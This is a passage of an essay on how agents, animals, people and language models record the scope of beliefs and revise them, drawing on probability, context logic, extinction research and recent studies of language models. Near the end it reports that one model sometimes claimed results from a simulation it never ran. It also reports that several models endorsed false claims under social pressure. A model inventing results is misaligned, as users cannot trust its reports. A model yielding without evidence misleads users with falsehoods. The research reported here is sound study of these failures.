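The best rate is 0.2 when the noise has 20 times the variance of the steps, and 0.5 when it has twice their variance. If nothing ever changes, the best rate shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up, so that every observation counts equally.

People seem to adjust their learning rate in the right direction. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues found that people making choices for rewards learned faster when the chances of reward kept switching than when they stayed the same. In a later experiment in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.68 in a volatile condition, close to the ideal of 0.75, and 0.03 in a stable one.

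How the brain does this is less clear. Behrens and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracks volatility. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* reports more recent evidence that this region responds to prediction errors instead. *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity* suggests the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus, as an alternative.

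Choosing a learning rate is hard because noise and change can look the same at first. After five straight losses, the agent can't tell whether the machine has changed or she has been unlucky. At a 70% payout rate, the probability of losing five particular plays in a row is only 0.002, but such a run is quite likely to occur by chance over a few hundred plays. If she mistakes noise for change, she discards a good estimate, while the opposite mistake leaves her with a bad one. She would do better if she could see what had changed, for example that the owner had just opened the machine.

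## Recording the conditions under which a belief holds

If the gambler sees the owner open the machine, she can keep her old estimate for the old setting and start another for the new one, rather than averaging all the results together. If the owner later switches back, she can use her old estimate again.

When a belief works in some conditions and fails in others, an agent can narrow its scope instead of discarding it. To do so, she has to notice that two beliefs that seem to conflict may both be true. The computer scientist Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, imagines a robot called Roberta who believes that John is tall and hears from Stan that John is short. They argue until they realize they mean two different people. Perlis also separates beliefs that were wrong all along from beliefs that were true until the world changed. An agent that records dates can keep the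 second kind as true beliefs about the past.

### A rule that works for half the patients

Suppose the doctor with the bad rule sees a group of patients who all have normal test results. Half walked in complaining of nausea, and the other half came by ambulance after someone found an empty pill bottle beside them. Her rule, that a normal result means no poisoning, is right for 95% of the walk-in patients but only 10% of the ambulance patients.

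| Policy | Errors, walk-in | Errors, ambulance | Errors overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always trust the rule | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Never trust it, and assume poisoning | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Trust it only for walk-in patients | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same, but misread the group one time in ten | 14% | 18% | 16% |

Over all patients, the rule is right 52.5% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. A doctor who kept only that figure would drop the rule, even though it is very useful for walk-in patients. In the third row, she trusts the rule for walk-in patients and assumes that ambulance patients are poisoned whatever the test result. She then errs on 5% of walk-in patients and 10% of ambulance patients, with each group making up half of the total.

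The last row supposes that she puts one patient in ten in the wrong group, perhaps because nobody mentioned the bottle. She then applies the wrong policy and is nearly always wrong, on average 92.5% of the time:

0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.925 = 0.16

More than half of her errors involve a tenth of the patients. She still does better than with the unrestricted rule as long as she misreads fewer than about 47% of them.

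That result depends on both groups being common. A narrow exception helps only if she can reliably recognize when it applies. If only one patient in 100 comes by ambulance and she still misreads one in ten, always trusting the rule gives 5.9% errors, while going by the apparent group gives 14%, because most of the people she takes for ambulance patients are walk-in patients. By Bayes' rule, only 8% of those who look like ambulance patients really are, so the rule has an 88% chance of being right about such a patient and she should go on trusting it.

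Standard probability theory can express the scope of the rule as a condition on her credence, which is 0.95 given a walk-in patient and 0.10 given an ambulance patient. The hard part is finding out which conditions matter and recording them.

### Korzybski's indexes and dates

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer, proposed using ordinary language to record the conditions under which a belief holds. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), he attached numbers to general terms to mark individual cases. *Korzybski* (Kodish 2014), a sympathetic biography, gives his example of houses. Some have termites or hidden flaws, so house₁ is not house₂, and a buyer has to inspect the one she is considering. Korzybski also attached dates, writing "science 1933" because he expected later readers to check his statements about science and perhaps revise them.

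*The Relation of Semiotics to General Semantics* (Read, 1987) lists five such devices. Besides indexes and dates, Korzybski used "etc." to show that a description leaves things out, quotation marks around terms he distrusted, and hyphens to join what language wrongly separates, as in "space-time".

Korzybski expected a great deal from them, writing that the abuse of symbols, like the abuse of food or drink, makes people ill. Reviewers disagreed sharply about his book. Kodish reports that the *Psychiatric Quarterly* called it "a source book of ideas and inspiration" and that several psychiatrists took it up. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* called it "neither scientific nor sane", and the philosopher Ernest Nagel found no merit in it. General semantics, the movement Korzybski founded, peaked in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *General Semantics*, and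 its critics considered it a pseudoscience.

The fairest criticism came from the philosopher Sidney Hook, who objected in *Some Social Uses and Abuses of Semantics* (1938) to the claim that bad habits of language cause wars, revolutions and insanity. He compared this claim to a belief in magic words, only in reverse. Hook accepted that clear language helps people discuss cancer or unemployment, but thought finding their causes was a job for biologists and economists.

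Hook's division seems right. Nobody has shown that people who index their nouns become saner, but dating a belief takes almost no effort and helps its holder know when to check it again. The more important limitation here is that an index marks two houses as different without showing which differences matter. A doctor who indexed every patient and drew no conclusions from one to the next would avoid overgeneralizing but would not learn from experience.

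### Truth in a context

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted computers to reason explicitly about scope. His standard example was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that recommended antibiotics. He pointed out in the 1980s that if a doctor told MYCIN about a patient with cholera, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. MYCIN's rules depended on the hospital already treating everything else, but nothing in the program recorded that condition. *A Brief History of Context* (2009) suggests that a contextual version of MYCIN would state the context in which its advice about medication is correct.

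McCarthy's notation for this, which *Qiana* (2026) dates to 1993, is

ist(*c*, *p*)

It means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. If *p* is the doctor's rule, and we ignore its few failures within each group, she can write

ist(walk-in, *p*) and ist(ambulance, not *p*)

Without the contexts, *p* and "not *p*" contradict each other. With them, the two statements are consistent, and she can store both.

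She also needs rules for moving between contexts. *Distributed First Order Logic* (2015) describes one called "enter context". If she knows from outside that *p* is true in the walk-in clinic, she may use *p* directly when reasoning inside the clinic. Another rule limits her conclusions to the context in which she draws them. If *p* implies *q* in a context and *p* is true there, then *q* is true there, though it may not be true in other contexts.

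A logician called Saša Buvač extended the notation in 1996 so that one statement could cover many contexts:

for every context *c*, if *c* has the property *F*, then ist(*c*, *p*)

For example, the doctor could say that in every hospital that uses this brand of test, the test misses one poisoned patient in three. This states the scope of her belief, so she can use it to predict how the test will perform in a hospital she has never visited.

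For two groups of patients, she can just write "if the patient walked in, then *p*". But McCarthy thought of contexts as "rich" objects that nobody can describe completely. In the cholera case, for example, no one at MYCIN's design meetings would have listed "the patient is getting fluids" among the conditions for prescribing tetracycline. Naming the whole situation lets a reasoner refer to conditions she hasn't listed.

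*Context as a Spurious Concept* objects that McCarthy formalized contexts without saying what they are. McCarthy had compared his project to group theory, the branch of algebra that studies operations such as addition. But mathematicians found the right abstraction after observing that different kinds of numbers behave alike, and nobody had made the corresponding observations about context. This is a strong objection to the logic as an account of how language works. It matters less to an agent keeping records, who can use the notation for whatever conditions she finds useful. The more serious problem for her is that ist(*c*, *p*) is either true or false, so it cannot represent a rule that holds 95% of the time unless she puts the 95% into *p*.

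### What a conclusion depends on

An agent also needs to know which conclusions to reconsider when a condition turns out not to hold. The usual theory of belief revision does not help here, because it does not record the reasons for a belief. Computer scientists built programs that do record them, called truth maintenance systems. Jon Doyle described the best-known early one in 1979, and Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version in 1986.

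In de Kleer's system, each conclusion has a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose the doctor concludes that a patient has too much of the drug in his blood, for two separate reasons:

- The laboratory reported a high level. This depends on the assumptions that the laboratory labelled the sample correctly (*L*) and that its analyser works (*W*).
- He has been taking a double dose and his kidneys clear the drug slowly. This depends on the assumptions that the pharmacy's record (*R*) and an old kidney test (*K*) are right.

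Her conclusion has the label {*L*, *W*} and {*R*, *K*}. She also infers that he should stop taking the drug, and this conclusion inherits the same label. She can then follow the news as it comes in.

| What happens | Assumptions she still accepts | Is the level too high? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | *L*, *W*, *R*, *K* | Yes, for both reasons |
| The laboratory says it may have swapped two samples | *W*, *R*, *K* | Yes, because of *R* and *K* |
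| The pharmacy finds that the record belongs to another man | *W*, *K* | She has no reason left to think so |
| The laboratory confirms that the sample was his | *L*, *W*, *K* | Yes, because of *L* and *W* |

She never has to repeat the medical reasoning. At each step she only checks whether she still accepts every assumption in at least one of the sets. In the third row, the conclusion and the advice to stop the drug both lose their support, but she doesn't infer that the level is normal.

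The system also uses labels to handle contradictions. If a second laboratory reports a normal level, then *L*, *W* and the assumption that the second analyser works (*V*) can't all be true. De Kleer called such a set a "nogood", and his system removes from every label any set that contains it. The doctor can still reason from *L* and *W*, or from *V*, but not from all three. The system doesn't choose between them, so she needs evidence to decide.

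The method has two drawbacks. Labels can become very long, since 20 assumptions can form more than a million sets, although in practice most sets never appear in a label. More importantly, a label can contain only the assumptions that somebody wrote down as assumptions. If the doctor builds "a normal result rules out poisoning" into her reasoning as a fixed rule, it will not appear in any label, and she cannot use the labels to trace a mistake back to it.

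### Fear that returns in another box

Animals also seem to keep old beliefs but limit them to certain conditions. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then gives a rat a mild electric shock, the rat comes to fear the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. The rat then acts as though it no longer believes that the tone predicts a shock.

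Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles showed in 1979 that extinguishing a learned fear does not erase it. They trained rats to fear a signal in one box, then extinguished the fear in a different box by presenting the signal without shocks. When the rats met the signal in the first box again, the fear came back, although they had received no more shocks. Bouton called this renewal, and he and others later found it in many kinds of learning, including in people.

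Renewal also occurs in a third box, where the animal has experienced neither the shocks nor the extinction, though the fear is usually weaker there. So fear carries over to new places more readily than extinction does. Bouton proposes that animals treat the first thing they learn as general and the second as an exception tied to its context. This is reasonable if dangers are worth fearing everywhere until shown otherwise. But it is a problem for treatment, because someone who loses a fear of spiders in a therapist's office may be afraid of them again at home.

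Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, explained such results with a model in which the animal infers hidden causes. It assumes that each trial comes from some cause it can't see, and asks whether the latest trial comes from a familiar cause or a new one. Before the animal considers what happened on the trial, the probabilities are

familiar cause: *N* ÷ (*t* + *α*)

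new cause: *α* ÷ (*t* + *α*)

where *N* is the number of earlier trials that came from the familiar cause, *t* is the number of all earlier trials, and *α* is the animal's readiness to posit new causes. The model then applies Bayes' rule to what happened.

Suppose a rat has had 20 trials with a shock, all in the first box and all from one cause, and *α* is 1. The familiar cause then starts with odds of 20 to 1 against a new cause. Suppose the rat also estimates how often a cause produces a shock, or a given box, by adding one imaginary case of each kind to those it has seen. A trial without a shock then has a probability of 1/22 under the familiar cause and 1/2 under a new one.

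- If the first tone without a shock comes in the same box, the probability of a new cause is 0.22. The rat mostly revises what it thinks about the old cause.
- If it comes in a different box, which would also be surprising under the old cause, the probability of a new cause is 0.86. The rat mostly learns about the new cause, and its belief about the old one hardly changes.

When the animal is back in the first box, the old cause becomes probable again and the fear returns. Gershman, Niv and others later tested a further prediction. If shocks become rarer gradually, no single trial is surprising enough to suggest a new cause, so the animal should revise the old belief instead of storing an exception. Rats given this gradual treatment did show less fear later than rats whose shocks stopped all at once.

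This result is good evidence for the model, but it complicates the advice to record the conditions under which a belief holds. The rats that noticed a change of context kept their outdated fear intact. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the shocks might start again.

### Pushing against a robot arm

Researchers can measure the same process in people in finer detail by studying movement. In *Contextual Inference Underlies the Learning of Sensorimotor Repertoires*, James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert (2021) had people reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot arm. The arm pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, and people learned to push back. The arm pushed in one direction for a long period, then briefly in the opposite direction, just long enough for people to unlearn their first response.

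The robot arm then held each person's hand in a straight channel. People could make no errors there, but the arm could measure how hard they pushed against the walls, which showed what force they expected. With no further training, the push they had learned first gradually came back. In another version, people felt the first force again on just two trials during this phase. Their old response returned at once and lasted, which is hard to explain if they were relearning it.

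In the researchers' model, a person keeps a separate memory for each context and constantly estimates how likely she is to be in each one. These probabilities determine how much each memory contributes to her next movement and how much it changes after an error. If she is 80% sure that she is in one context, its memory contributes 80% of the force she expects and receives most of the correction after an error. Her behaviour can therefore change quickly when she changes her mind about which force she is facing, even if she has learned nothing new about any of them. The model fitted the data better than a rival with one fast memory, one slow memory and no contexts.

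This limits what we can conclude from experiments on learning rates. When people seem to learn faster in a changeable environment, some of the speed may come from switching between memories they already have. Still, an experiment with a robot arm concerns motor memories, which people may not be able to put into words. It doesn't follow that people do, or should, keep their opinions about politics or medicine in separate compartments.

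### Networks that forget

Artificial neural networks can lose old lessons when they learn new ones without keeping the two separate. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the first. The network used the same connections for both sets, and training on the second changed those connections without preserving what they did for the first.

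Neural networks can forget much less when they use context. In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) trained a network on 100 tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different way. A technique that protects important connections from change gave an average accuracy of about 82% over all the tasks. Also switching off a different 80% of the network's inner units for each task raised accuracy to about 95%. Switching off units without protecting connections gave only about 61%, so separating contexts helped a lot only when combined with some protection for what the network had already learned.

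The researchers told their network which task it was doing. *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) showed how much this can matter. Its networks learned the ten digits one pair at a time. With one widely used method of protecting connections, accuracy was about 99% when the network was told which pair a digit came from. When it had to choose among all ten digits, accuracy was about 20%, roughly what a network would score if it had retained only the last pair. Part of this gap arises because choosing among ten digits is harder than choosing between two, but methods that do very well when contexts are labelled can fail completely when they aren't.

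Large language models still lose old knowledge when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general questions. Ordinary training lowered its score on those questions by 89%, and a popular method that uses fewer computing resources lowered it by 71%. When they instead gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily, the score fell by 11%. The inputs determine which slots change, so nobody has to label the contexts.

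Besides using separate storage, a learner can protect old knowledge by making the smallest change that fits the new evidence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training by reward with training on example answers. At the same level of success on a new task, training by reward caused less forgetting. The amount of forgetting depended largely on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task.

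### An agent that writes down its beliefs

In all these networks, whatever records the scope of a lesson is a pattern of numbers that nobody can easily read. A 2026 system keeps the record in plain text. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, had one language model improve the program around another. The second model never changes. The first, a coding agent, edits the instructions and tools that the second works with, tests the result on a set of tasks, and tries again. Normally the agent sees old scores and logs but not the beliefs that led to its earlier edits. Here it keeps them in a document, and each belief has seven parts:

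- a claim that evidence could refute
- the conditions under which the claim applies
- a confidence from 0 to 1
- a status (hypothesis, confirmed or refuted)
- the evidence for it
- the evidence against it
- roughly how many failures it explains

Before each test the agent writes down what it expects to happen. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the result and adds, revises, merges or removes beliefs. It can revise a belief by changing its scope.

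In one run, on a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, the agent saw that evidence was getting lost in long histories and predicted that having the model answer from a short summary would help. The summary fixed five tasks but broke four others, because it replaced answers that were already correct. The agent kept the summary but used it only when the model's own answer was empty or a placeholder. Five more tasks then succeeded, no task that had passed before failed, and the pass rate on the 40 training tasks rose from 0.450 to 0.575.

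This is the same kind of narrowing that rescued the doctor's rule. But the gain of five tasks out of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks. It may be partly luck, because the relevant tasks had been switching between success and failure from one round to the next, according to the agent's own notes.

On tasks not used for training, the method beat an otherwise identical agent without the belief document on all five benchmarks, by 0.022 to 0.152. Each comparison used one run per method. To tell whether recording scope produced the gain, we need to look at what each test changed.

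| Test | What the comparison agent or document lacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | The belief document and all the predicting and grading | Pass rate 0.022 to 0.152 lower on new tasks |
| Free notes | Any required structure, though it keeps a file between rounds | Average of 0.427 against 0.467 in three short training runs |
| Falsified document | True content, though the format stays the same | 0.460 of predicted improvements came true, against 0.538 |

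None of these tests removes only the conditions. The main comparison removes everything at once, so the gain could come from writing predictions, from keeping evidence, or from having notes at all. The comparison with free notes is too noisy to rule out the last explanation, since scores varied by up to 0.13 between runs of the same method. The test with the falsified document is the most careful, and it suggests that the beliefs contain real information, but the falsification changed the document's claims about causes and effects in general. The sample beliefs that Chen and colleagues print have no separate entry for conditions, which appear only in the wording of the claims.

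The study supports keeping an explicit and regularly tested record of beliefs, but it doesn't show how much recording the conditions adds. To test this directly, a researcher could give two agents the same document, with the conditions deleted from one copy, and compare their predictions.

One of its failures better shows why scope should be recorded. In a benchmark of simulated phone apps, the agent had built a program that gave the model all of its own notes at every step. This worked because the original model wrote short notes, but the program did not check for that condition. When the researchers substituted a wordier model at its highest effort setting, the notes no longer fit in the space available, and the program returned nothing on 99 of 372 tasks. The pass rate was 0.516, against 0.685 for the program built without a belief document. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot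 detect such a change or discount old evidence after it.

### What narrowing costs

An agent who divides her experience into contexts has fewer cases to learn from in each one. Suppose a rule holds about 70% of the time and she has seen 100 cases. Her estimate of that rate will typically be off by about 0.05. If she splits the cases evenly among ten contexts, each estimate will typically be off by about 0.14, and some contexts will look very different from others by chance alone.

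With two equally common contexts, we can work out when splitting pays. Separate estimates have more random error, while a single estimate is wrong about both contexts if they really differ. If *p* is the overall rate and *n* is the number of cases, separate estimates are more accurate on average when the true rates differ by more than about

2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a rate of 0.7, this is 0.09 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 1,000. The doctor's difference of 0.85 would justify a split after very few patients, but a difference of 0.05 would justify one only after more than 300.

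She can compromise between a single estimate and separate ones, as statisticians often do. The estimate for each context starts at the overall rate and moves away from it as cases from that context accumulate. Suppose she treats the overall rate of 0.7 as worth ten cases. If the rule holds in the first three cases in a new clinic, her estimate for that clinic is (7 + 3) ÷ 13, or 0.77. If it holds in 95 of the first 100, her estimate is 0.93. This compromise is usually the best policy, because it lets an agent record a possible difference early without relying on it too soon.

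The other drawbacks are harder to reduce. The agent has to work out which context she is in, and, as in the example of the rare ambulance patients, she can lose more by getting it wrong than she gains by distinguishing the contexts. She also has to decide what to do in a context she has never met, where none of her records apply. And, as with the frightened rats, every new context gives her another way to explain away evidence that should have changed her mind.

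### Telling a limit from an excuse

Suppose the doctor's colleagues show her a poisoned patient with a normal result, and she says that the analyser was cold that morning. They show her another, and she says that he had just eaten. After 30 such cases, her rule has 30 exceptions and fits every case so far, but it is useless because she finds each exception only after learning that the rule failed.

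Philosophers call an exception ad hoc when it is added only to excuse a failed prediction. A clinician can avoid this by allowing only exceptions she can check before she knows the outcome. If eating spoils a test, she can ask the next patient when he last ate and, if it was recently, predict a misleading result.

Even an exception she can check in advance may be a coincidence. If she looks through 20 irrelevant facts about her past patients, such as the day of the week, and uses the common standard that accepts one in 20 false patterns, there is a 64% chance that at least one fact will seem to matter. She should therefore test the exception on patients she didn't use to find it, because a false pattern has only a one in 20 chance of passing again.

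Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence she needs. Suppose she proposes that her rule holds for 95% of walk-in patients and 10% of ambulance patients, while the rival hypothesis is that it holds for 52.5% of both groups. She then sees five new patients from each group, and the rule holds for all the walk-in patients and none of the ambulance patients. Each success among the walk-in patients favours her proposal by 0.95 to 0.525, and each failure among the ambulance patients favours it by 0.90 to 0.475. Multiplying these ratios across all ten patients gives odds of about 470 to 1 in favour of her proposal, if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand.

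If she had a good reason to expect the difference, ten perfect cases are plenty. An empty pill bottle makes poisoning likely before anyone runs a test, so a normal result should count for less. But if she picked the condition from 1,000 she could equally have named, she should start with odds of about 1 to 1,000, and ten perfect cases still leave the exception more likely false than true. Another ten would bring the odds to about 220 to 1 in its favour. She can therefore accept an arbitrary exception, but she needs more evidence for it than for one she had reason to expect.

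The belief document in Chen's study has some useful safeguards of this kind. The agent states in advance what result would refute its idea. In one case the score changed after an edit, but the logs contained no sign that the edited part had run, so the agent did not count the change as evidence. This caution was justified because results can vary even when the program stays the same. When the researchers ran an unchanged program four times on a set of database tasks, which they left out of their main results, 43% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. An agent that invented a condition to explain each of those differences would soon record many exceptions that don't exist.

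Newton's theory of gravity has met both kinds of exception. By the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than the theory implies, by 43 arcseconds per century on modern estimates. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. The idea was reasonable because he had predicted Neptune in the same way, and anyone with a telescope could test it. Astronomers searched for decades without finding the planet, and to keep believing in it they would have needed further excuses for why nobody could see it.

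Einstein's 1915 theory gave the right figure for Mercury and also showed that Newton's equations are accurate where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light. Elsewhere, Einstein's theory can be used to calculate how large their error will be. Engineers can check the gravity and speeds a spacecraft will encounter before they launch it, so they still use Newton's equations for most of the journey.

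## How well language models revise beliefs and judge their own certainty

The coding agent that kept a belief document recorded its confidence in every claim, but most language models keep no such record. They generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers have to decide which of a model's outputs count as beliefs before they can assess how well it revises them.

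### What counts as a model's belief

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use a deliberately modest standard, ascribing a belief to a model if it endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Sheryl, whose brain lesion left her unable to revise her view about the market, met a similar standard, but Helton still denied that she had a belief. The modest standard is enough for testing revision, because researchers can check whether a model's endorsements change when the evidence does.

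To put a number on a model's certainty, studies ask it to state a probability, read the probability it assigns to an answer token such as "yes", or infer a probability from its choices. These measures can disagree even when the model has made no mistake. If rain is 70% likely and the model must give a yes-or-no forecast, the best answer is "yes" every time, so a model that forecasts well might give that token a probability close to 1 rather than 0.7.

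The format of a question also affects the probabilities that models give. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for probabilities about everyday situations. When gpt-6.1-sol, a recent commercial model, gave a single figure, about a quarter of its answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. When Jhang instead asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, only 14% were that extreme. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the share fell from 42% to 5%. But the new format also reduced how much OLMo-2 changed its estimates after receiving new information, from an average of 20 percentage points to about 6, while the average change for gpt-6.1-sol fell only from 25 to 23. A small model can therefore appear resistant to new information partly because of the question's format.

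### Coins, animals and invented proteins

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, and had to predict the next one. A reasoner who starts by treating every bias as equally likely should give heads a probability of

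(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, the calculated probability of heads is 16/22, or about 0.73. Samanta and colleagues compared such probabilities with the probability each model gave to the answer "heads". The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models' probabilities often stayed too close to 0.5, and large models' often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

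Some of the overshoot may come from the wording of the prompt. The models were asked for a prediction, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time is always heads. A large model that gave "heads" a probability near 1 might therefore have been answering well, but its answer would then be a poor measure of what it had inferred about the coin. The small models' error is harder to explain this way, because a probability near one half is wrong for a clearly biased coin whether the models were predicting the outcome or estimating the coin's bias.

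In another task, the models were given 50 film ratings and had to identify which of four types of user had made them, then predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably lead to accurate predictions. The Bayesian standard had an advantage because it used the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models were given only the averages.

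Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested some newer models and let them reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. They used two tasks:

- In an invented world of proteins, the model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and a full description of how likely each result was for each class.
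- In a version of Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal. Here the standard was the model's own judgements. Its final probabilities had to match what Bayes' rule gives when applied to its estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer.

All five models in this part of the study did badly when they had to answer immediately. In both tasks, they eventually gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program using Bayes' rule did. Three of the five could also reason before answering. When they did, their answers about proteins were close to exact, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the program throughout. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Reasoning helped less in Twenty Questions, though Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

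A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula, so the answer required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported the results of a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program.

So language models that answer at once generally violate Bayes' rule, but models that can reason and calculate do so much less. But neither task tests a hard part of revising beliefs, which is judging how strongly evidence bears on a claim. The protein prompts supplied that information, and Twenty Questions used the model's own judgments without checking whether they were right. A model that followed the doctor's bad rule about normal test results every time could therefore get a perfect score for consistency.

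Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, combinations of bets that guarantee a loss, in models' answers to 30 sets of related forecasting questions. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When three models answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a sure loss in almost every comparison. Within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

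Separate chats with one model are a little like Christensen's married couple, who could each have coherent beliefs and still lose money together. The model has no access in one chat to its answers in another. That may excuse inconsistent answers, but a user who acts on both can still be harmed.

### When someone said it

Jhang's main experiment covered 15 configurations, including small open models, gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. For each item, the model read a description of a situation and judged how likely a statement was. Jhang then added a sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The prompt introduced the new sentence either as something "you learned" or with the words "Someone said that".

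All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the hearsay wording clearly reduced the movement, by 2 to 9 points. The table gives the average change in probability for three models, in percentage points.

| Model | Supporting fact | Supporting hearsay | Opposing fact | Opposing hearsay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
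| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |

Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but Jhang makes no claim about how much less, because nobody knows the right probabilities for these items. For a rough idea, suppose credence in a statement starts at 0.5, and a new fact has an invented probability of 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. Learning the fact raises the credence to 0.80. Hearing it from someone who is right nine times in ten raises it only to 0.74, so the movement shrinks by a fifth, from 30 points to 24. The average movement for gpt-6.1-sol also shrank by about a fifth, from 25.3 points to 19.9, so on average it treated an anonymous speaker as fairly reliable, which seems sensible.

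Hearsay also increased the share of gpt-6.1-sol's answers that moved in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7%. Mild doubt about a speaker should shrink a change without reversing it, though random variation can more easily reverse a smaller change. Both commercial models discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement. An agent that discounts only contrary evidence can grow more confident in a false belief, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Jhang noticed the models' uneven discounting only after seeing the results and didn't test it, so it may not hold up.

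These results suggest that findings about the general direction of updating carry over well from small models to strong ones. Findings about the size of the updates and the particular biases don't seem to, since OLMo-2 discounted supporting hearsay and took opposing hearsay at face value. A failure in a small model that answers without reasoning first is even weaker evidence about a strong model that does reason first.

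### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Models can also be trained to update their beliefs better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this in 2026 with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price stay the same, but the model has to infer them from the user's choices.

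Qiu's team trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, on the flights that users preferred. They trained another copy on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the earlier rounds. The program was sometimes wrong, because a few choices don't fully reveal a person's preferences.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. The copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, the copy trained on correct answers 69%, and the original model about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. This ranking is unsurprising because only the first copy had learned to imitate the program.

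When the copy trained on guesses disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and the beliefs of the copy trained on guesses were closer to the program's. When they transferred those beliefs into the other copy, it agreed with the program more often, but still less often than the copy trained on guesses. Training on guesses therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

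The program's imperfect guesses teach more than correct answers, probably because many different preferences still fit what the user has done after one round. The correct answer in the next round therefore depends partly on facts that nobody could have inferred, and training on it rewards lucky guesses and penalizes good reasoning. The program's guesses reflect what the evidence supported at that point.

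The training has clear limits. Even the better copy's recommendations differed from the program's one time in six, and more often when three of the user's five choices were random. The task also has a fixed list of at most 625 hypotheses, which combine five possible weights for each of four features. A user who cared only about the airline would fit none of them, and learning to update within a list doesn't teach a model to detect when the right hypothesis is missing.

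### Giving way without evidence

A model can also change its mind too easily. Sokol and colleagues tested this with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They started with false claims that every model rejected, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Earth is flat, or that 2 + 2 = 5. They then pressed each model for up to 20 turns to give way, without offering any evidence for the claim itself. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the claim or suspended judgement.

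The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted Barcelona as the capital after the researchers told them that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but later gave way to arguments that their confidence was merely a product of their training data. The researchers found some way to move every model they tested.

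By Bayes' rule, none of this pressure should have had any effect. A user is no more likely to demand agreement as proof of friendship if the Earth is flat than if it is round, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The argument about training data is cleverer, but it has the weakness Austin identified in general appeals to fallibility. It applies equally to everything a model has learned, so it gives no particular reason to doubt that the Earth is round.

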